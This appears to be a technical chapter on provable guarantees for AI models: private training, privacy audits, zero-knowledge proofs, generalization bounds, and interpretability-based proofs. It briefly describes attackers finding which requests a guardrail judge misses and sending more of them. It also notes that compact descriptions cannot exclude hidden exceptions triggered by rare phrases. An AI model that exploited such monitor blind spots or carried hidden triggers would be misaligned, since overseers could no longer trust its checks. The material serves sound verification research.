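The table compares VaultGemma's scores with those of an ordinary Google model of similar size and of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

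| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion weights) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. They also gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued them correctly. They found no exact or approximate memorization, whereas every ordinary Gemma model they tested had memorized some text.

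The guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person or one fact. Some documents appear up to seven times in the training data, and each copy counts separately. If a phone number appears in two sequences, the inequality applies twice and the factor becomes e⁴, or about 55. The 1% chance could then rise to 55%. With three sequences the factor is about 400, so the guarantee puts practically no limit on that chance. The same calculation limits the effect of data poisoning, but for the 250 poisoned documents in the previous section the factor would be at least e⁵⁰⁰.

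The value of δ is also less strict than it looks. Multiplying it by 12.7 billion sequences gives about 1.4, so a procedure that published one or two sequences in full could still satisfy the stated ε and δ by themselves. Private gradient descent doesn't behave like that, because training with the same noise also satisfies the definition with a slightly larger ε and a much smaller δ.

Companies can save money by using private gradient descent only for fine-tuning. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software behind VaultGemma, reports that Google has fine-tuned models with several billion weights this way. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, so the model can still reveal text it memorized before fine-tuning.

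### Removing records after training

When people ask a company to delete their data, exact unlearning requires the updated model to be identical to one retrained without those records. If the company has split its data among separate models, as in the voting defense against poisoning, it has to retrain only the affected ones. Approximate unlearning only requires the updated and retrained models to be statistically similar, usually as measured by an inequality like the one above, and certified unlearning adds a proof of this. A differentially private model already meets such a requirement for one record, but it is often much less accurate. Sosnin and colleagues note that some certificates rely on approximations that can be inaccurate for neural networks. They also object that current methods bound the distance between two sets of weights, and a small distance doesn't by itself guarantee similar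 behavior.

### When the code does not match the proof

A privacy guarantee depends on whether the developers ran the training procedure correctly, and nobody can verify that from the finished weights. The definition of privacy compares probabilities over all possible runs, and a run without noise may end with weights that a private run could also have produced.

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) refuted one published method's privacy claim in *Debugging Differential Privacy*. The method's code trained a digit classifier to 98.9% accuracy, supposedly with ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The researchers trained 100,000 models on the standard MNIST digits and another 100,000 on the same digits plus one mislabeled image. They guessed that a model had been trained on the extra image if its error on that image was below a threshold. This test flagged 4,922 of the models trained with the image and 174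 of those trained without it.

With ε = 0.21, the first number should be at most about 1.23 times the second. Even after a generous allowance for chance, it was 16 times as large, which puts ε above 2.79. The cause was a bug in the noise calculation. One example could shift a batch's average gradient by the full clipping limit, but the code divided by the batch size once too often and so assumed a shift 4,096 times smaller. This made the noise too small by the same factor. The developers acknowledged the mistake and began increasing the noise, which makes the classifier considerably less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar bugs in other private training code.

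Such audits usually need well over 100 training runs, according to *Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues, 2026). This takes too much computation for large models, so newer audits use a single run. The auditor prepares many test records, called canaries, and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor uses the model to guess which canaries were included. If ε is 2 and δ is 0, no method of guessing can be right more than 88% of the time on average, so 950 correct guesses out of 1,000 would refute the claim. Canaries can interfere with each other, which weakens the audit, so Dagréou and colleagues design them to reduce this interference. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) applies audits to a fine-tuned model with 12 billion weights.

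A privacy proof gives an upper bound on ε, and an audit can give a lower bound. If an audit finds nothing, the attack may have been too weak.

Cebere and colleagues look for bugs inside the code instead. They run a program on two datasets that differ in one record, with the same random numbers both times, and compare the intermediate values. They found 13 violations in 12 open-source privacy libraries. One library could set its noise to zero under certain settings. Opacus, a library for private gradient descent, used the exact number of records in its calculations, although its definition of privacy treats that number as secret. This error matters mainly for small datasets. They found no violation in JAX-Privacy, but the test covers only the datasets and parts of the code that it runs. Rounding can also break a guarantee if it affects how the computer generates the noise, but rounding the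 finished weights does not.

Audits offer even less protection against a dishonest trainer. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) proves, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that querying a trainer or a model can never establish any privacy guarantee.

### Proving which computation ran

A company can instead prove cryptographically that it ran the procedure it described, and a zero-knowledge proof lets it do so without revealing the data or the weights. It first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that prevents it from changing the data or weights later. Then it expresses the computation as equations between whole numbers. Most of a network's computation is long sums of products. A method called sumcheck checks a claimed sum of a million terms in 20 short rounds, with the verifier sending a random number in each.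 A false total has almost no chance of passing. For functions such as softmax, the company proves that each pair of input and output values appears in an agreed table.

The table shows the resources such proofs require in 2026. The first row comes from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), the next two from the review *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), and the last from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Hardware and settings differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

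| What the proof establishes | Size of the model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| The model produced this text | 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| One fine-tuning step followed the stated method (LoRA) | 3–13 billion | 122–249 seconds |
| A step of private gradient descent included the clipping and noise | Up to 11.2 million | 0.34–8.5 seconds per example |
| The model has a stated score on text chosen by an auditor | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, covering the main operations |

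Proofs of inference, the ordinary use of a finished model, are becoming affordable. Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself and cost 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. They are suitable only for models with public weights, because about 19,000 proofs would reveal enough to reconstruct all the weights. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that keeps the weights hidden and handles a model that uses about 16 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token.

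Proofs of training still take far more computing time. Proving one fine-tuning step takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. VaultGemma's training processed about 52 billion sequences, counting repeats. At 8.5 seconds per sequence, proving the clipping and noise would take one processor core about 14,000 years. VaultGemma is also about 90 times as large as the largest model in that row of the table.

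For simpler models, Bell and colleagues can verify private training without checking every step. Their method minimizes a series of error functions and adds noise after each minimization. The privacy proof requires only that each solution be close enough to the minimum. A verifier can confirm this from the slope at the solution, however long the search took. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, verification took 3 hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for an earlier method. But the theory requires an error function with a single valley, which deep networks don't have.

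Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, cite an estimate that proving a large training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000. They propose that the developer commit to intermediate results during training and later prove only the parts an auditor picks at random. They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training, not counting the proofs, but they have not built the system. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a cheaper check, in which a protected area of an ordinary processor monitors private training on graphics processors, but people have to trust the maker of the ordinary processor.

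All these methods prove which computation ran, but not whether it was a good one. Cebere and colleagues stress that a proof of execution doesn't validate the algorithm's privacy claim. If a company had committed to the faulty code that Tramèr and colleagues examined, its proof would have been valid even though the noise was 4,096 times too small. A proof of inference likewise doesn't show that the model's answer is true, and it may not cover the original model. Solberg's proofs apply to a version that calculates only with whole numbers, and its most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions in a test.

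The method of Liang and colleagues comes closer to certifying quality, because the company commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test text and so cannot train the model on that text. But the result is still a score on one test, and the proof doesn't cover how the company trained the model.

### Why honesty has no comparable procedure

Privacy limits how much a model can depend on each record, and adding noise reduces that dependence whatever the record contains. A procedure that ignores its data and returns random weights is perfectly private, with ε = 0. But an honest or helpful model has to get particular things right, and adding noise doesn't make its answers more accurate.

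A developer who wanted a guarantee of honesty like the privacy guarantee of private gradient descent would need a precise definition of honesty and a limit on how much less honest one training step can make the model. Clipping limits how far an example can move the weights, but even a small move can change an answer from true to false when the two are almost equally likely. No known kind of noise or clipping makes up for false statements in the data. Private training can still learn the outdated refund rule from the earlier example, because learning it doesn't depend much on any single record.

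Developers can train a model on people's ratings of its honesty, but a theorem about that training would be about the ratings, and people sometimes rate false answers highly. Theorems about training can also prove an upper limit on a model's average error on new data, if each example comes with a correct answer for comparison.

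## Generalization bounds for language models

A generalization bound is a proved upper limit on a model's average error on new data from the same source as its training data. Like a privacy guarantee, it can hold even if no one knows what algorithm the network has learned. The bound depends on the error on the training examples, the number of examples, and a measure of how freely training could adapt the model to them.

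### A bound from the length of a description

For a model chosen before the data is drawn, Hoeffding's inequality from the section on fine-tuning bounds the probability that the true error exceeds the measured error on n independent examples by more than t. That probability is at most e^(−2nt²). The bound doesn't cover a trained model and its own training examples, because training picked the model for doing well on them. Similarly, if a million people each guess 20 coin flips, there is a good chance that one of them gets all 20 right despite being no better at guessing than the others.

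The remedy is to make a claim about every model that training could pick:

1. Before seeing the data, fix a code that describes each possible model by a string of bits, with no string forming the beginning of another. If L is the length of a model's description, the values 2^(−L) for all the models then add up to at most 1.
2. Give each model a share of the total failure probability δ, namely δ × 2^(−L).
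3. Set e^(−2nt²) equal to that share and solve for t.

The result is the compression bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the code satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

Since the inequality holds for all the models at once, it holds for the trained model, whatever the training method. The table shows the largest gap between the two errors that the inequality allows for n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01.

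| Length of the description | Gap |
|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 5.9 percentage points |
| 10,000 bits | 18.6 points |
| 100,000 bits | 58.9 points |
| 1,000,000 bits | 186 points (vacuous) |

The gap reaches 100 points at about 290,000 bits, or 36 kilobytes. At 16 bits per weight, that is enough to store 18,000 weights, slightly more than an ACAS Xu network has.

Random labels show why the description length matters. If 100,000 yes-or-no labels come from coin flips, every model has a true error of 50%. The bound then implies that, with 99% probability, no model with a 1,000-bit description has a training error below 44%. Memorizing all the labels takes a description of about 100,000 bits.

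### Networks that can memorize

Classical learning theory measures the capacity of a class of models, meaning how flexibly the class can fit any set of labels. Its central theorem, explained in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026), is that a class has uniform convergence if and only if its capacity is finite. Uniform convergence means that, given enough data, whatever its source, training error is a reliable guide to true error for all models in the class at once. The capacity of a neural network grows with the number of weights, so for modern networks the resulting bounds are vacuous.

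*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that standard image networks, with unchanged training settings, fitted the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly even when the researchers replaced every label with a random one. These networks misclassified 90% of new images, the same error rate as guessing among ten classes. A bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples is the same for random and true labels, so it can't guarantee an error below 90% for the same network trained on the true labels, however tightly it is calculated. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that an informative bound must also use something else, such as the size or compressibility of the weights or the structure of the data.

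The same experiment can be used to check newer claims. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, report upper limits of 30 to 56% on the errors of 30 unmodified networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their computable bound is the training error plus a quantity that depends on how the images fall into regions, but not on the network. With their simplest choice of regions, this quantity is 36.7 percentage points for every network. A network that had memorized random labels would have no training error, so the formula would give it a limit of 36.7%, although it could only guess on new images. Unless a further condition excludes such networks, the bound can't be valid, so these figures are not yet guarantees.

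*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) constructs cases where uniform convergence fails even when it is applied only to the networks that gradient descent finds. In these cases, every classifier that gradient descent produces has a true error below some small ε, yet uniform convergence over just these classifiers gives a bound above 1 − ε, which is almost uninformative. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) adds that this doesn't rule out uniform convergence as an explanation when training explicitly penalizes large weights.

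The first useful bounds for neural networks came from PAC-Bayes theory, in which the developer fixes a probability distribution P over models before seeing the data, and training produces another distribution Q. The bound covers the average error of a model drawn from Q. Where the compression bound has L ln 2, this one has the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from P, which is 0 when the two are equal and grows as training moves Q away from P. If Q puts all its probability on one model and P gives that model probability 2^(−L), the divergence is L ln 2, and the formula is almost the same as the compression bound. Spreading Q over many models can tighten the bound, because weights don't need a precise description if small random changes to them have little effect on the error. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this approach to obtain non-vacuous bounds for networks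 that classify handwritten digits.

### Bounds on predicting the next token

The tokens in a document depend on each other, so a bound that needs independent examples must count whole documents, and a modern language model has hundreds of times more weights than training documents. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier researchers obtained non-vacuous bounds this way only by compressing models more than a hundredfold, which made them perform much worse. A later approach counts tokens instead, and bounds how well the model would do if each token were redrawn at random while the text before it stayed fixed.

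The error here is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token, averaged over the text and measured in nats. Guessing evenly among about 7 tokens would give an error of 2 nats, since e² is about 7.4. Finzi and colleagues describe the model by storing its weights with a few bits each, and they use a sharper inequality than earlier work, one that accounts for how much the error varies. They work through a typical case with 20 training tokens per weight, 3 bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

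| Source of the gap | Nats per token |
|---|---|
| Length of the description | 1.2 |
| Variation of the error between tokens | 0.03 |
| Mixing in a small uniform probability, so that no error is infinite | 0.5 |
| Loss of quality from the coarser weights | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.8 |

The training error in such a case is about 2 nats, so the bound is 3.8 nats. Guessing uniformly among 45 tokens would give the same error, while guessing uniformly among the whole vocabulary would give 10.8 nats. The bound is therefore far from vacuous, but it allows a gap nearly as large as the training error.

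Finzi and colleagues tested the theory on the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion weights. When developers increase model size and data together in the proportion that makes the best use of computing power, the number of tokens per weight stays constant. In larger models, the error varies less between tokens and quantization does less harm, so the bound becomes tighter with size.

This guarantee covers new tokens that follow prefixes from the training text, but it doesn't directly cover new documents. It applies to the quantized and smoothed model, rather than to the original.

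### Requential coding

Storing a model's weights is a wasteful way to describe it. A network with a billion weights that was trained on only ten sentences has a short description, because anyone could repeat the training from those sentences. Quantizing the network still leaves a billion low-precision numbers to store. An older method, prequential coding, instead transmits the training data in compressed form and lets the receiver repeat the training. Its weakness is that it must encode the data exactly, including the parts no model could predict.

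Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, avoid both costs. They train two models, a teacher that learns from real data and a student that learns only from text it generates itself. Both start from the same weights, and each training step of the student works as follows:

1. The student generates a numbered series of candidate batches, using random numbers from a generator whose starting value, or seed, is public.
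2. The teacher accepts one candidate, by a rule which ensures that accepted batches have the same distribution as text written by the teacher.
3. The code records the number of the accepted candidate.
4. The student trains on that batch.

The receiver needs the starting weights, the seed, the training rule and the recorded numbers. With these, it can regenerate each accepted batch, repeat each step and end with exactly the same student, without the teacher or the real data.

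For example, suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and the teacher has learned this, but the student still gives heads and tails equal probability. In the simplest acceptance rule, the teacher accepts every head the student proposes and one tail in nine, so 90% of the accepted flips are heads. More efficient rules choose among whole series of flips. For long series, they need only about 0.53 bits per flip to record the choices, which is the KL divergence between the two models. Once the student has also learned the 90% probability, the teacher can accept the first candidate every time, and recording the choices takes almost no bits. Prequential coding would still need 0.47 bits for every further flip, because it records which flips came up heads.

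The length of the code is therefore roughly the sum of the disagreements between teacher and student over training. The number of weights doesn't appear in this sum. A larger model can often reach a given error with a shorter code, because it learns faster from each batch and stays closer to its teacher. Qiu and colleagues shorten the code further by occasionally resetting the teacher to the student's weights and retraining it on real data until it is as good as before. The student isn't updated during this retraining, so it adds no bits to the code.

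Nobody produces these codes, because the number of attempts needed to find an acceptable candidate can grow exponentially with the disagreement. But the bound requires only that a code of a certain length exists, and Qiu and colleagues can compute that length by drawing batches directly from the teacher. This takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. They also prove that the actual length stays close to the computed one. For a model with 100 million weights, they estimate that the two differ by less than 1% with 99% probability.

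### What the shorter codes prove

Qiu and colleagues compared the methods on models with about 100 million weights, trained on 2 billion tokens. The data were web pages from FineWeb and OpenWebText and images from CIFAR-5M, read one pixel at a time. The new code used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than prequential coding, whose codes were longer than the uncompressed weights. It used fewer than 4 bits per weight on all three datasets, and well under 4 on OpenWebText and CIFAR-5M.

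For language models trained with 20 tokens per weight, the new code uses about 1 bit per weight. Putting this into the formula of Finzi and colleagues, with the vocabulary and variation from their example, gives a gap of about 0.7 nats. With 4 bits per weight and no loss of quality from quantization, the gap would be about 2.1 nats.

On both FineWeb and CIFAR-5M, the bound improved as the models grew, even when the amount of data stayed the same. The largest FineWeb models had a billion weights. On OpenWebText, with single-character tokens, the bound fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the model grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights. When data grew in proportion to model size, the number of bits per weight fell steadily, following a power law on FineWeb and CIFAR-5M once the smallest models were left out. The gap would shrink to zero if this trend continued forever, which the measurements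 do not prove.

The code also gets longer as the model memorizes its training data. When a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its training error kept falling, but the code length grew faster, so the best bound came after about one pass through the data.

The bound holds for the student, which has never trained on real text. A company that deploys the teacher gets no guarantee from this method, but it could deploy the student instead, since the student's error is close to the teacher's.

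*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) shows how to turn an error bound for a simple substitute classifier into one for the original model. Whenever the original is wrong, either the substitute is wrong too or the two disagree. The original's error is therefore at most the substitute's error plus the rate of disagreement, which the developer can estimate from new inputs without labels. On CIFAR-10, a compressed substitute gave a bound of 35.1% for a network whose test error was 5.8%. The tightest bound, 17.4%, came from a substitute trained on a random subset of the examples, so that the remaining examples could serve as an ordinary test set.

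The same idea can compare a model with its quantized version. For two language models that classify product reviews, Bazinet and colleagues proved that quantizing to 4 bits would raise the average error by at most about 2 percentage points.

The guarantee from an ordinary test set is still hard to improve on. With 10,000 held-out labeled examples, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap between measured and true accuracy at 1.5 percentage points with 99% confidence, for a model of any size. Compression bounds are more useful when labeled data are too scarce to set aside, or when the aim is to understand why training works.

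### Bounds for fine-tuned models

A fine-tuned model can have a very short description, because the sender and receiver can both start with the model before fine-tuning, and the code only has to describe what changed.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) applies this to a common way of training models to reason. The model writes answers, a program scores them, for example by running tests on code, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The basic bound doesn't account for the element of chance in the model's answers, so Zhu and colleagues treat the random numbers used in sampling as part of the data. Each answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the random numbers and the weights.

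They first trained a teacher in the usual way, starting from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. They then trained a student to imitate the teacher by changing only a few numbers that control fixed adjustments to the weights. Finally, they rounded each of these numbers to one of five levels. On average, the student's change to the weights was 14,796 times as compressible as the teacher's, and the student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy.

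The method gave lower limits on accuracy for math, programming, general knowledge and database queries, each with 439,000 to 2.5 million training problems. The limits were 9–51% above the accuracy of the starting model and 6–11% below that of the student. In the three smaller domains, the part of the gap caused by limited data was 7–8%. In the basic formula, with about 450,000 problems, a gap of 7–8% corresponds to a description of roughly one kilobyte.

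Fine-tuning changes to guardrail classifiers, also known as judges, can be described in even fewer bits. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, fine-tuned five judges on four safety datasets. Their most compact version changes a judge with 8 billion weights using 80 bits, made up of one 2-bit number for each of 32 layers and a 16-bit scale. The basic formula with 80 bits, 792 examples and 95% confidence gives a gap of 19 points. Lamb and colleagues use a sharper inequality, which gives smaller gaps when the judge misclassifies few training examples.

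On the largest dataset, with about 300,000 examples, the compact judges had certified error limits of 17–23%. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning gave vacuous bounds for every judge on every dataset, and the judges it produced on the largest dataset took 0.8 million to 28 million bits to describe. But the compact judges' test errors on that dataset were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than with LoRA.

Both results assume that the starting model doesn't depend on the examples used for the bound. This assumption fails if the pretraining data included the same math problems, and a short description of the later change then no longer limits how much the model has memorized. Developers who use public datasets may be unable to check for this overlap.

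### Where gradient descent ends

The bounds above accept any training method. Other theorems concern gradient descent itself and prove where it ends, but they need strong assumptions.

One group of theorems shows that gradient descent brings the training error of a sufficiently wide network to zero with high probability. The theorems assume that the weights start at suitably scaled random values, the error is squared error, the steps are small, and no two training inputs are multiples of each other. The required width usually grows as a high power of the number of examples. In such a network each weight barely changes during training, so the output changes almost linearly with the weights, and linear problems have no suboptimal local minima where training could get stuck. These theorems hold for random labels as well as true ones, so they don't prove that the network will be right about inputs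 outside the training set.

When many settings of the weights fit the data, it matters which one gradient descent reaches. For example, suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has a single training example with inputs 1 and 2 and desired output 5. The weights (5, 0) fit it, and so do (1, 2) and infinitely many others. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to their inputs, so starting from zero it can move only along the line through (1, 2). With small enough steps, it ends at (1, 2), the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Researchers call such a built-in preference an implicit bias.

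The corresponding theorem for classification concerns the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. Suppose a model classifies a number x by the sign of wx + b, and its training data consists of a positive example at x = 3 and a negative one at x = 1. Any boundary between 1 and 3 classifies both correctly. With the usual logistic error and small steps, the weights grow forever, but the boundary converges to 2, as far as possible from both examples. Whenever a linear rule can separate the training data, a linear classifier trained this way converges to the boundary with the largest margin, though very slowly.

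For ReLU networks with several layers, the known result is weaker. It assumes that the network has no bias terms, that the training steps are infinitely small, and that the network already classifies every training example correctly with a low enough loss. The direction of the weights can then settle only where the network meets a necessary condition for the largest margin. A network can meet this condition without having the largest margin, just as the top of a small hill can be flat without being the highest point in the area.

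These assumptions fit language models badly. The same text can continue in several ways, so no model can predict every token with certainty, and developers usually stop training long before the training error reaches its minimum.

### What an average leaves open

A generalization bound limits a model's average error on data from one source. A model can therefore satisfy a 5% bound and still be wrong on every case of one kind, if that kind makes up 5% of the data. If users later send only cases of that kind, the model will always be wrong, even though the bound still holds for the original source.

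Zhu and colleagues state that their bounds fail when the model is used in a different domain, unless the developer has labeled examples from that domain. Lamb and colleagues assume that the prompts, the monitored model, its settings and its system prompt stay the same. An attacker breaks this assumption by learning which requests a judge misses and sending more of them.

Rare failures are a problem even when the input distribution does not change. If a model fails with probability p, the chance that n independent samples contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p equal to one in a million, this chance falls to 5% at about 3 million samples, so ruling out a higher failure rate at 95% confidence takes about 3 million samples with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one. At a failure rate of one in a million, a service that answers 100 million requests a day would still average about 100 failures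 a day.

A guarantee requires many more examples if it reuses the training data instead of fresh test data. For a model that gets every training example right, a sharper version of the compression bound limits the true error to (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n. Even with a description of only 1,000 bits (L = 1,000) and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), bounding the error at one in a million takes about 700 million examples without a single mistake. Some researchers instead try to estimate the probability of rare failures from the weights, without sampling the failures.

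A generalization bound does not identify which function the model has learned. Two models can have the same training error and description length but still give different outputs on inputs outside the training data.

### Does a simple description help?

Supporters of compression reply that a model with a short description has little room for anything except the regularities that explain the data. Training seems to favor simple functions, and Qiu and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks learn functions far simpler than their weights could express. The reply is partly right, since a model with an L-bit description can't store more than L bits of arbitrary facts.

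Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems connect good generalization with the simplicity of a class of models, and that no theorem connects it with the simplicity of a single model. They argue that when researchers call a network simple because its weights are small, they suggest a guarantee that nobody has proved. The compression bound is consistent with this objection. Its proof uses only the fact that at most 2^L models can have descriptions of L bits, so it would work equally well with a code that gave the shortest strings to the strangest functions.

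Whether a solution counts as simple also depends on how people record the data. In the example with the solution (1, 2), if someone records the second input in units ten times as large, its value is 0.2 instead of 2. Gradient descent from zero still finds the smallest weights that fit, but they now describe a different function. For a new case with inputs 0 and 1 in the original units, the first model returns 2 and the second about 0.1, and the training example provides no evidence for one answer over the other.

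The descriptions are also too long to rule out unwanted behavior. An exception for one rare phrase might add 200 bits to a description. With 100,000 examples, going from 1,000 to 1,200 bits raises the bound on the gap only from 5.9 to 6.5 points. At 1 bit per weight, a model with a billion weights has room for 5 million such exceptions. The 80-bit descriptions of the judges don't rule out unwanted behavior either, because they cover only the changes and leave out the 8 billion original weights and anything those weights contain.

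Even a preference for the simplest rule that fits the data can lead to the wrong rule. From 1901 to 2099, every fourth year is a leap year. The actual calendar also skips the leap day in century years not divisible by 400, but this exception makes the rule longer and affects none of those dates. A learner trained on weekdays from this period that chose the shortest rule would get all of them right. From March 1, 2100, its answers would be one day off, until the next skipped leap day increased the error to two days.

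## Proofs and estimates built from an explanation of the network

The proof for the written checksum network was short because all its hidden nodes depended on one total, so 145 cases covered all 10¹⁶ card numbers. A trained network may also carry out a fairly simple algorithm, even though nobody planned it. If interpretability researchers can recover that algorithm from the weights, they can use this explanation to shorten a proof about the network or to estimate its behavior without running it.

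### The largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy. Each has one attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions. The head weights the four numbers, and each number then adds to the scores of the 64 possible answers in proportion to its share of the attention.

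The researchers reverse-engineered one network, found a simple algorithm, and confirmed it in the others. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, and the head copies whatever it attends to. If the two largest numbers are 50 and 45, the 50 gets nearly 500 times as much attention as the 45, so the network returns 50.

The simplest proof of a network's accuracy uses none of this and consists of running the network on all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million. The result is exact, but each number added to the sequence would multiply the computation by more than 64.

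A shorter proof uses the fact that the numbers contribute separately. For example, in the sequence 20, 30, 50, 10, the right answer is 50. Its margin over any wrong answer is the sum of a contribution from each number, and the network is correct if every margin is positive. Apart from small effects of position, each margin is halfway between the margins for 20, 20, 50, 10 and 30, 30, 50, 10. If the network is right about both of these sequences, it is also right about the original. The last number has to stay in place because the attention depends on it. The proof therefore checks only sequences with at most three different numbers, and assumes the worst order for each.

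The shortest proofs involve checking only pairs of numbers and use the rest of the explanation, such as the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size and hardly at all on the last number in the sequence. The table gives averages over the 151 networks. Its last column is the number of values that still have to be looked up for a proof because the explanation doesn't supply them.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained values |
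|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Pairs of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Pairs, without regrouping | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The last two rows differ by regrouping, which shows how understanding the network improves a bound. Suppose one part of a score is 5y and another is −5y + z, where y is 0 or 1 and z is between −1 and 1. The sum is z, so it can't fall below −1. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gets 0 and −6, for a total of −6. A prover who knows that the second part depends mostly on y can move −5y into the first part. The first part is then always 0, and the bound becomes −1.

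Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, 100 of them variants of the pairs proof, and tested the approach on 604 more networks trained on sequences of other lengths. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds. Among proofs of the same length, the bounds were tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

These proofs remain valid even when the explanation is wrong. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) explicitly requires the verifier to return a valid lower limit on accuracy whatever explanation it receives. Without this rule, an "explanation" could simply be a claim that accuracy is high. Because a bad explanation can only lower the limit, the limit can be used to grade explanations.

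### Small errors in the worst case

The attention scores in these networks come from multiplying several weight matrices. The product is almost entirely one simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next. Replacing the product with that pattern causes little error, but computing the product takes work that a shorter proof is meant to avoid. Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each matrix separately and assuming that the leftover errors combined in the worst way. Their bound on the total error was then orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting bound on accuracy useless.

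If 10,000 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, their sum is typically about 1, but if they all have the same sign, it is 100. A proof has to allow for 100 unless it includes a reason why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless errors, and suspect that often no short reason exists. The errors cancel because their signs follow no pattern, and the only way to prove that they cancel in a particular network may be to do the whole calculation.

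### Other small networks

The same difficulty appears in a later paper, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which studied 151 transformers that add numbers modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours, where 40 + 30 is 11. These networks represent numbers as angles. Earlier researchers had described the hidden layer's inputs and outputs, but had checked the computation between them by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that the layer's 512 nodes together approximate an integral, the area under a curve. Each node contributes roughly the area of one thin rectangle, and these areas add up to nearly the exact area.

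This explanation lets Yip and colleagues bound the layer's error for all inputs with computation proportional to the number of weights. In the network they studied most closely, the proved bounds were 48 to 70% of the size of the correct value, while the actual errors were 3 to 5%. The bounds are loose because the proof assumes that the curve moves away from the top of every rectangle as steeply as it ever can, and that errors in neighboring rectangles never cancel. They could see that these errors partly cancel, but had no efficient way to prove by how much. The bounds apply to the hidden layer and don't show that the network's final answers are right.

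Wu, Jaburi and colleagues obtained guarantees about final answers. They mainly studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so 14,400 pairs. Two earlier teams had published conflicting accounts of how networks do this, and neither account led to a useful bound. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found structure that both had missed. Their verifier uses it to build an idealized network, then calculates a bound on how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. For example, if the right answer leads by 5 points in the ideal network and no score in the real network is off by more than 2, the right answer still leads by at least 1. The verifier ran three times as fast as checking every pair and proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. Its description leaves out rounding, so these guarantees assume exact arithmetic.

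### Explanations from a second network

People had to write each of these proofs by hand for one kind of network and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to generate a proof from a crosscoder, a second network trained to rewrite the internal values of many layers as combinations of a few features. The proof bounds the error from this rewriting as it passes through the layers, and the bound can grow from layer to layer, as interval bounds do.

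The experiments used small language models that write children's stories. The method gave an informative bound within a single layer, but not for a whole model. Part of the error arises where several features act on the same node. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the strongest feature's average share of a node's input from 30% to 60%, and the crosscoder still reproduced the original values almost as well.

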